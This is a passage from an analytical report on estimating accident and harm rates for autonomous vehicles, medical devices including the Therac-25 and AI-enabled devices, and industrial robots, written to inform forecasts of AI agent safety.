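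However, the two analyses disagree about individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix, while Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. Some of the difference must arise because IIHS included crashes without injuries. Waymo's weighting by district may also raise its San Francisco benchmark, and Waymo acknowledges that the share of crashes people report may vary by place. A forecaster can trust the overall reduction more than the ranking of cities.

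Critics also object that the companies supply the data. Waymo points out that federal rules require it to report crashes, and that anyone can download the reports and mileage and repeat the calculation. IIHS more or less did so, but it used Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so its agreement with the company tests the analysis more than the data. The federal order does not require companies to report their miles, and IIHS could not calculate a rate for any company except Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

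Because mileage data were missing, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The study covers 828 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and roughly half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one.

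This fits Waymo's own breakdown. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below. The 88 rear-end crashes made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Because other drivers cause many of them, better software could prevent only some. The people around a driverless car therefore limit how far its crash count can fall, and that count overstates how many crashes the car itself caused.

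Jang also found that the federal files can mislead researchers. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, a rival that stopped operating after a serious pedestrian crash in 2023, entered a remote operator. A search for "None" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a poor guide to severity, because companies tow any automated car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

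Empty cars also distort the comparison, since nobody inside can get hurt. Driverless cars had no passenger in about half of their crashes. Their more severe crashes injured someone 28 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for roughly two fifths of the gap. Waymo has a reasonable answer for its own results. Its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

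There is more reason to doubt the crash descriptions than the counts, because operators write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to read them and checked the results against separate data on where the vehicles touched. The contact data showed the automated car hitting the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Incident reports for AI agents are likely to have the same weakness when the company that runs the agent also writes the report.

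### Whether the rate fell with experience

If autonomous vehicles are more dangerous soon after deployment, their crash rate should fall over time. Waymo's three serious crashes are too few to compare early and late periods, so testing this requires a more common outcome.

There are now enough injury crashes to estimate a useful rate, but at first there were not. After 7.1 million driverless miles there had been about three, a rate of 0.41 per million miles. Waymo (2023) estimated at the time that the cars had prevented 17 injuries. The rate over all 271.3 million miles is higher, at 0.67, but this doesn't show that the cars got worse. The interval around the early figure runs from 0.09 to 1.23 per million, so the true rate could have fallen or risen substantially. Anyone who had treated 0.41 as exact would have forecast about 111 injury crashes over the full distance, when the actual number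 was about 180.

Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed provide clearer evidence. Waymo cites an earlier count of 34 in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The later total works out at about 80, so about 46 happened in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. If the rate had stayed constant, there would be about a one in a thousand chance of so many of the crashes falling in the early period. Easier streets are unlikely to explain the drop, because the human benchmark barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.61 per million. The newer cities don't explain it either, because Waymo's rate is similar in all five.

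So the rate roughly halved, although a change in how Waymo identifies these crashes could explain some of the drop. The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, but nobody can tell from the combined totals whether one update made the cars worse.

Waymo did much of its learning under supervision before its cars drove without a driver. It covered its first million miles between 2009 and 2015 with people at the wheel, and opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020. A company that releases an agent to a million customers after a few months of testing can't assume that its agent starts at the same point on the learning curve.

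The fall would have been almost impossible to see without mileage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the press-based AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were almost uncorrelated (0.12). When the researchers used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sets of phases matched barely more often than they would by chance.

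They then divided the number of incidents in the database by the autonomous miles in California's records. The raw count was flat while the rate per million miles declined, and they concluded that growth in driving explained the number of incidents. Their reasoning about exposure is sound, but the decline is weak evidence that the underlying rate fell, because a trend at least that steep would appear by chance 27 per cent of the time if the rate were constant. The airbag figures are much stronger evidence of a fall. Most AI agents have only the equivalent of the press database, with no compulsory reports or public record of exposure.

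### Deaths

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. Reyes is a Texas injury lawyer whose firm seeks clients after such crashes, so the list needs checking against other evidence. Local news also reported the death in Dallas, but the other two entries rest on federal crash reports and police statements as Reyes summarises them. The table includes Uber's crash for comparison.

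| Date and place | What happened | Evidence on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018, Tempe | An Uber test car hit a pedestrian | The NTSB blamed the operator and Uber's safety practices, among other factors |
| January 2025, San Francisco | Several vehicles collided, one of them a Waymo | Initial reports did not blame the Waymo |
| September 2025, Tempe | A motorcycle hit the rear corner of a slowing Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider | Police identified the other driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge, which leaves the first impact unexplained |
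| August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo | Police said nobody was at fault |

The Dallas crash shows how easily a count can mislead. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that the man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) gives the same order of events in its headline. But Axios wrote that an SUV struck the man "and then" a Waymo did, which readers could easily take to mean two separate failures to stop. According to EVwire, Waymo said its car detected him about 150 feet away and began slowing before the SUV hit him. A database could correctly record one death involving a Waymo, but nothing published so far indicates that the Waymo caused it.

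Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a crash on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* adds that an oncoming vehicle hit one of the stopped Waymos at speed, and that the critically injured person was reportedly the oncoming vehicle's driver. If that driver dies, the number of deaths involving Waymo cars will rise to four, even though both Waymos were stopped. Waymo's measure would also count this crash twice, because it counts vehicles.

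Waymo cars do hit people. In January 2026, one struck a nine-year-old crossing in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB. Waymo's figures for Los Angeles include no serious crashes, which suggests that police did not classify the child's injuries as serious.

A death rate requires deaths and miles that cover the same period and places. The 271.3 million miles end in June 2026 and do not include Dallas, so only two deaths count. The rate is 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.09 to 2.7. Human drivers, at one death per 86 million miles, would have had about three deaths over the same distance, a difference too small to show that either is safer.

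A more favourable calculation counts only deaths that a Waymo is known to have caused. There are none, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. This is almost exactly the human rate, because Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND. But the human rate includes every road death, whoever caused it. Excluding deaths caused by others from only one side of the comparison would make any careful driver look safer than average. If every fatal crash involving a Waymo is counted, and there are no further deaths, Waymo would need about 620 million miles before the upper end of its interval fell below the human rate. Even that comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths rather than crashed vehicles.

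Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, for the same reason. It points instead to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The reconstructions are a useful test of known dangers, but they can't show how often the cars would create new ones, such as by stopping where a human driver would keep going.

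The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks a case "unknown" if it has no report by publication. According to Reyes, federal reports from June 2025 to July 2026 include four Waymo crashes labelled as serious with hospitalisation. With the two earlier deaths, that makes six candidates. Some may have happened outside the area or period that Waymo's count covers, and police may have judged some injuries less severe. But if all six belonged in the count, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent, with an interval from 77 to 96.

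### How far operators differ

Forecasters who treat autonomous vehicles as a single group would miss large differences between them. Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, with employees aboard to monitor the cars, and reported 14 crashes in the first eight months. The news site Electrek estimated that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, which gives a rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles, with an uncertainty interval of 10 to 29.

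A fair comparison requires crashes reported under the same rules, and most of these crashes are minor. Reyes counts 1,200 such crashes involving Waymo cars from June 2025 to July 2026. Waymo drove about 220 million driverless miles between the start of 2025 and June 2026, most of them in the period Reyes covers. Its rate was therefore roughly five to seven crashes per million miles, about a third of Tesla's.

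Tesla's mileage is the weak point in this comparison. If its cars had driven 1.6 million miles, their rate would be about 9 per million, and the interval would include Waymo's rate. Tesla was also just starting, while Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers for five years. On the other hand, Tesla's monitors should have prevented some crashes, and Waymo's cars had nobody at the wheel to do so. If only about a fifth of Tesla's reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, as IIHS found for automated cars generally, the comparison includes only about three such Tesla crashes.

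The estimates for deaths are much further apart. Uber's rate of 33 per 100 million miles is about 45 times Waymo's 0.7, although the two intervals overlap. The vehicles did much the same job on the same kind of city street, and both companies tested in the Phoenix area. The companies differed in how much testing they did beforehand, how well they supervised their staff and which safeguards they left on. A forecaster who uses Waymo's rate for a new agent assumes that the agent's developer has prepared as thoroughly as Waymo did, and should ask for evidence of that first.

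## Reading the record of medical devices

Computers have controlled medical machines since the 1970s, so medical devices have a much longer accident record than self-driving cars. In the United States, most of that record is in one public database. It contains millions of reports but not the number of times devices were used, which would be the equivalent of miles driven, so a forecaster has to find that number elsewhere or do without it.

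### The adverse-event database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and collects reports of suspected harm in a database called MAUDE. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which must then report them to the FDA. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

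The person filing a report only has to believe that the device may have been a factor in the harm, so a report doesn't establish that the device caused it. A company can file one without admitting fault, and often nobody has examined the device. The number of reports can also differ from the number of events, because one report may summarise several events and several people may report the same event.

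Nobody knows what share of events is reported, either. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) cites a 1980s US government study that found the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At that time only manufacturers and importers had to report, and Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. The share probably also differs by type of event, since a broken instrument that hurt nobody is easier to ignore than a death.

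Hospitals don't tell the FDA how often they use a device, so ten reports could come from a thousand operations or a million. This is one reason the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices.

That warning is about to matter more. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for all its adverse-event reports and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide for manufacturers, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the platform to graph device reports automatically and warns that outsiders may misread them. A graph of reports per year without usage figures will show a rise for almost any device that sells well.

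### Therac-25: six overdoses from eleven machines

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the US and Canada. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target, using a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a dangerous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. AECL left many of these out of the newer machine and relied on software instead.

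Two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, came from a timing fault. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then corrected it. By then the software had begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays. This took about eight seconds, and the software checked for corrections only at the start. Another part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The first patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180.

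A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. While the operator prepared a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

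Leveson and Turner's account shows how people explained each injury at first.

| Date and place | First explanation | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Her doctor suspected the disease or a normal reaction, and AECL said the suspected malfunction was impossible | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | AECL blamed a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault | Died of cancer that November, with severe radiation damage to the hip |
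| December 1985, Yakima | AECL ruled out the machine and the operator, and the hospital recorded "cause unknown" | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler | AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem | Died of complications five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler | The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima | AECL suspected the turntable position and found the software fault after about a week | Died of complications in April, having already had terminal cancer |

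Dismissing one accident made it easier to dismiss the next. After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The Yakima hospital relied on that claim when it decided that its patient could not have had an overdose. AECL also told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar accidents, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton. Hospitals had no duty to report accidents, and the FDA learned of the Marietta accident only after those in Tyler.

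The machine's readings were misleading too. An overdose overwhelmed the radiation sensors, so the screen in Tyler showed a dose far below the prescribed one. It also displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals didn't explain. Operators were used to such messages; one clinic had 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine irradiated her patient again.

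The machines went on sale in late 1982, and regulators recommended stopping routine use in February 1987. Even if all eleven had run for that whole period, the rate would have been at least one overdose per eight machine-years. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. AECL did not justify this figure, and it excluded programming errors from the analysis.

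However, other hospitals had used the machine since 1983, apparently without incident, and the machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose. It then had two in three weeks. The same operator ran the machine both times, and practice had made her a fast typist. The fault occurred only when someone finished a correction within eight seconds, so her experience made an overdose more likely. The Poisson model assumes a constant rate and independent events, and both assumptions were wrong here.

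After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software fault in the Therac-20. New students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions had been blowing the machine's fuses up to three times a week, but its protective circuits stopped the beam and nobody was hurt. The blown fuses were better evidence than the injury count, which would have led a forecaster to conclude that the software was safe to reuse. Removing similar safeguards remains tempting. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson notes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

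### Surgical robots: what dividing by procedures can show

With surgical robots, researchers could at least estimate exposure, the number of operations performed. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, found 10,624 reports in MAUDE from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. Most of the reports were about the da Vinci robot, which isn't an agent, because a surgeon at a console controls its instruments throughout. The researchers took the number of operations, about 1.75 million, from the manufacturer's annual reports and investor presentations.

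The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, but the number of operations rose tenfold, so growth in use explains a large part of the increase. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, with a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 93. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still describes the study as the most comprehensive source of adverse-event data on surgical robots.

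The true rate of harm may have changed even though the reported rate stayed constant. If the share of injuries reported had doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, the true rate would have halved. Reporting habits certainly changed. The manufacturer altered its reporting practices in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. About two thirds of the injury reports from all 14 years reached the FDA in 2013 alone. Alemzadeh and colleagues assigned events to the year of the operation when they calculated rates, and many of the 2013 reports must have concerned earlier operations. Given such delays, some injuries from 2012 and 2013 had probably not been reported when the study ended, which could make a rising rate look flat.

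Malfunctions were the only type of event for which the researchers could estimate the share reported to the FDA. The database had 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, while studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3, which suggests that about 15 per cent were reported. But the hospitals' figures ranged from 0.4 to 8. A rate of 8 would put the share at 6 per cent, while a rate of 0.4 would mean that the database contained more malfunctions than happened.

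Dividing deaths by operations also doesn't separate deaths that the robot caused from deaths that merely followed its use. The 144 reported deaths amount to one per 12,000 operations, but only five of the reports described a malfunction, or one per 350,000. The true rate of deaths that the robot contributed to could lie between these two figures or outside them, since many reports gave almost no details and many deaths may never have been reported. The researchers read the 86 death reports filed before 2013. Half gave the ordinary risks of surgery as the cause, 12 per cent the patient's health and 7 per cent a mistake by the surgical team. The rest gave no cause.

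The reported death rate also varies with the type of operation. From 2007 to 2013, there were 5.7 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, but 52 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. These riskier operations made up about 4 per cent of the total. If their share had doubled, the overall death rate would have risen by about a quarter without any change in the robot. An AI agent's harm rate could rise in the same way if customers gave it dangerous tasks more often.

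There is some evidence of early improvement. Malfunctions per operation fell after 2006, although the rates of broken instruments and electrical sparking did not. Alemzadeh and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of reports from 2003 to 2009, which found that malfunctions became less common with experience and newer robots, while the number of injuries didn't change and deaths increased. The first few years are the hardest to assess. Injury and death reports for 2004 and 2005 were so few that the researchers had to combine them with 2006, which could have hidden an early peak in harm.

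### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The software in AI-enabled devices is closer to that of agents, though most only advise a doctor, for example by marking a possible tumour on a scan. Nearly all reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but usually doesn't have to test it on patients. The Therac-25 went through the same kind of review.

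*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department overseeing the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers, but the records are public and anyone can repeat the count.

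The 43 per cent figure exaggerates how early the recalls came. Many of the devices were new, and a device cleared in 2023 could not have reached its fifth year by 2024, let alone been recalled in it. If every device had been on the market for only a year, all of the recalls would have come in the first year.

Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6 per cent of devices had no recall within one year, 93.5 per cent within three and 91.8 per cent within five. A device therefore had a 3.4 per cent chance of recall in its first year. For devices not yet recalled, the chance fell to about 1.6 per cent a year over the next two years and 0.9 per cent a year over the two after that.

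This decline is real, but it doesn't prove that devices became safer with age. As with the bathtub curve, the defective ones may have dropped out. If manufacturers only ever recalled one device in 15, and each of those had a 50% chance of its first recall in any year until it happened, first recalls would halve each year even if no device became safer.

Recall counts don't measure harm, because manufacturers may recall a device before it hurts anyone or leave a harmful one on the market. The most common reason for recalls in the study was a diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls, but the study didn't count injured patients. It also excluded software updates that companies hadn't labelled as recalls, so a dangerous fault fixed in a routine update wouldn't appear in its data. Even a recall that follows an injury can reveal little about the harm. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's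 letter to US hospitals didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. The FDA put the recall in a class for products that were unlikely to cause serious injury, but four more overdoses followed.

The study's main finding is that devices with no reported clinical validation (evidence from patients or their data that a device works) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That would mean little on its own, since the 510(k) route doesn't require trials and many devices that were never recalled had none either. The odds ratio is better evidence because it compares recalled devices with those never recalled.

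The data still don't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, which would lead to more recalls even if their devices were just as good.

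Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices that lacked information about clinical studies. Their result is only a partial check on the earlier study, because many of their 903 devices must also be in it. Devices with reports of incorrect use had about three times the recall rate of others, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7, which just includes 1, or no difference.

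### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on the market. A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared FDA reports from before and after the change. Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over the next four years, the FDA received at least 100 reports, and at least ten people were injured.

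Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, an increase far too large to be chance. But Reuters gave no figures for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation didn't change. Use of a new device can grow that much, since operations with surgical robots rose tenfold in seven years. News coverage and lawsuits may also have encouraged people to report.

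Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the device or its AI to any injury. The company is right that a report cannot establish cause, but this doesn't explain why the number of reports rose so much. Integra could help explain the rise by publishing how many operations use TruDi each year.

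Even a higher rate per operation would not show that the AI was responsible. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi gave the wrong position for an instrument. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points. An investigator would need to find out whether the AI affected the displayed position and whether other parts of the software changed at the same time.

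Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. One alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the strokes shouldn't count as two independent events. His technique, the type of patient he treated or the equipment in his operating room could have contributed to both.

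Reuters also searched for reports about any device on the FDA's list of AI products, which had grown to 1,357 devices. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A forecaster who attributed all 1,401 to AI would probably greatly overestimate its failures. The true number could be lower than 115, because some of those problems may have come from ordinary software, or higher, because a doctor may not realise that an algorithm caused a wrong reading. In 16 reports, people said that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one such event and that no patient was harmed.

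### Early rates and pre-market review

The record of medical devices gives little evidence that new devices harm more people per use at first. The two measures that clearly fell, malfunctions of surgical robots and first recalls of AI devices, count faults instead of injured patients. Reported injuries from surgical robots stayed level once there were enough operations to measure them. Hospitals had used the Therac-25 for about two years before its first known overdose, although the machines in Marietta and Hamilton had each been running for only about six months. A forecaster could reasonably expect an agent's users to find more faults in the first year than in later ones, but shouldn't assume that injuries will fall in the same way.

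Pre-market review may be one reason for the lack of an early peak. Suppose companies design 100 devices. Ten would injure one patient in 1,000, and the other 90 would injure one in 100,000. If all of them went on sale and were used equally often, they would injure about 11 patients per 100,000. If reviewers rejected eight of the ten dangerous designs, the rate would be about 3. Later withdrawals would also lower the rate less, because fewer dangerous devices would be on sale. The database cannot show the size of this effect, because devices that never reached patients have no accident record.

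How much risk a review removes depends on what it examines. Reviewers who accept a new device because it resembles an older one are forecasting from past accidents. That forecast can fail when a company keeps the older device's software but removes its safeguards, as the maker of the Therac-20 did with the Therac-25. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often cite older products that had no AI. Reviews may also have become less thorough. According to current and former FDA staff, the agency's main unit for assessing AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in 2025.

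Even a careful review misses problems that appear only in wider use. The National Academies note that once a device is on sale, doctors may use it on many more patients and on different kinds of patients. Similarly, an agent's users can give it tasks that its developer never tested.

A forecaster who uses an early harm rate from medical devices should therefore check what review the agent has been through. If a hospital deploys a scheduling agent that no regulator has examined, the rate for reviewed devices is probably too low a starting point, even if the agent is otherwise similar to those devices. In the example above, the rate would be too low by a factor of more than three, but nobody knows the real factor.

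## Reading the record of industrial robots

Robots have worked in factories since 1961, much longer than self-driving cars have been on the roads. They have killed few people, and most of those deaths happened after someone entered the space where the robot moved. The death rate therefore depends on how often people enter that space, as well as on how reliable the robots are.

### The deaths of Williams and Urada

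Robert Williams, 25, worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where automated one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched castings from a five-storey storage rack. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level to look into a malfunction, and a cart struck him from behind and crushed him, as the Michigan Court of Appeals recounted in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987). (The court dates his death to 26 January, other accounts to 25 January.) The machine kept running, and about half an hour passed before anyone found him.

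Williams's family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury ordered Litton, which built the system, to pay $10 million, and Litton settled for less without admitting negligence. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had promised to train its workers and keep them out of the rack unless the lockout was on. A lockout shuts a machine down and keeps it off while someone is inside. The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), ruled against Litton because the family had accused Litton itself of negligence and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a claim. The ruling did not settle whether Ford had broken the alleged promise, so the case never established how much each company contributed to the death.

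Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had gone to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but he jumped over the barrier and apparently started the robot by accident. The robot pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. Labour inspectors concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the robots. Kawasaki removed the robot and put man-high fences around the plant's other two.

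Factory robots of Urada's time repeated stored movements and could not recognise a threat. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) nevertheless repeats a more dramatic version of his death, in which the robot worked out that pushing him into the next machine was the best way to remove a threat. The inspectors' conclusions don't support this version, and a forecaster who believed it would think the case a much closer parallel to AI agents than it is.

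### What counts as early

The deaths of Williams and Urada did not come early in calendar time. Williams died 18 years after an American car plant installed its first robot (date from Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). Urada died 13 years after Japan's first domestically made robot, which Kawasaki Robotics' *50th Anniversary* dates to 1968.

Suppose American factories used an average of 2,000 robots, an invented figure, over the 18 years without a known death. That would be 36,000 robot-years, where one robot-year is one robot in use for a year. If robots caused ten deaths per million robot-years, there would still be a 70 per cent chance of no deaths in that time. The 18 years would therefore be weak evidence that the first robots were safe.

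A workplace can also be new to robots long after other workplaces have adopted them. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes an investigation into the death of a die-cast operator in July 1984. His company had bought four robots in the previous two years and put two into use. He had 15 years' experience of die casting, but had finished the robot manufacturer's training course less than three weeks before the accident.

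Sanderson and colleagues, of the federal workplace safety institute (NIOSH), called this the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. Newspapers had reported the $10 million Williams verdict a year before this death. The researchers may not have heard of the case, or may not have regarded Litton's carts as robots. Either way, a forecaster relying on their paper would have dated the first American robot death five years too late.

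### Forty-one deaths in the United States

The main American count is Layne's, also made at NIOSH. It uses a national census of deaths at work, which combines death certificates, coroners' reports, news stories and other documents, and usually requires two sources to confirm that a death was work-related. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read each match to check that a robot was involved.

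The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them (83 per cent) and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases the description mentioned direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. At least 24 people (59 per cent) died during maintenance.

Schneier and Ottenheimer write that robots were "responsible" for these 41 deaths, but Layne counted deaths in which a robot was involved. That would include a worker who died in a fall while repairing a robot, even if the robot never moved. The search would also have missed any death whose description didn't contain one of the search terms. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more in a shorter period, presumably because the two counts used different definitions or search terms. Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues had already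 noted in *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland* that investigators had trouble separating robot accidents from those involving other machines.

Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. If factories used twice as many robots in the second period, the death rate per robot fell by about 42 per cent. But with that doubling, even a constant rate would put at least 19 of the 41 deaths in the first period about 6 per cent of the time. The true fall may have been larger, because the descriptions became longer and more detailed, which probably made later deaths easier to find.

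### How people come within reach

A fatal accident often starts with a small fault. A part jams or dirt covers a sensor, and the robot stops with its power still on. A worker goes in to fix the problem, the robot receives the signal it needs to continue, and it makes its next movement. Layne found details of the maintenance work in 17 cases, and 12 of these involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

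The die-cast operator's death in 1984 shows that safeguards can fail when they are poorly designed. His robot moved castings between machines in a 27-step cycle of about a minute. Two horizontal rails and a gate partly enclosed it, leaving gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends. He went in with an air hose, probably to clean scrap off the floor, although he had been trained not to and colleagues had warned him. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" meant to stop the arm if it swung out of control. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and his colleagues could not free him until they fetched a control unit from another robot. Afterwards the company replaced the rails with a fence that closed the gaps.

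Sanderson and colleagues compared his death with four in Japan, one of which closely resembles Urada's. All five victims were experienced and had gone in to deal with something they thought needed attention. They had bypassed safety measures, and the robots struck them from behind and trapped them against other equipment. The researchers wrote that these similarities "may clearly predict the circumstances of future robot-related fatalities". Five deaths were too few to predict how often people would be killed, but the researchers were largely right about the circumstances. Layne's much later count consists mainly of maintenance deaths and people caught in running machinery.

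Experts disagreed about what caused robot accidents. In 1985 the International Labour Organization (ILO) blamed most of them on human error, according to Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. But the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) cites Japanese investigations that traced more than half of robot accidents to faults in the control electronics and less than 20 per cent to human error. The Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reports that the Japanese labour ministry counted ten deaths in nine years, six of them after robots moved unexpectedly. These explanations are compatible, because most of the deaths required both a moving robot and a person within its reach. Where fences keep people out, even a robot with unreliable electronics can have a low death rate.

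### Deaths per million robot-years

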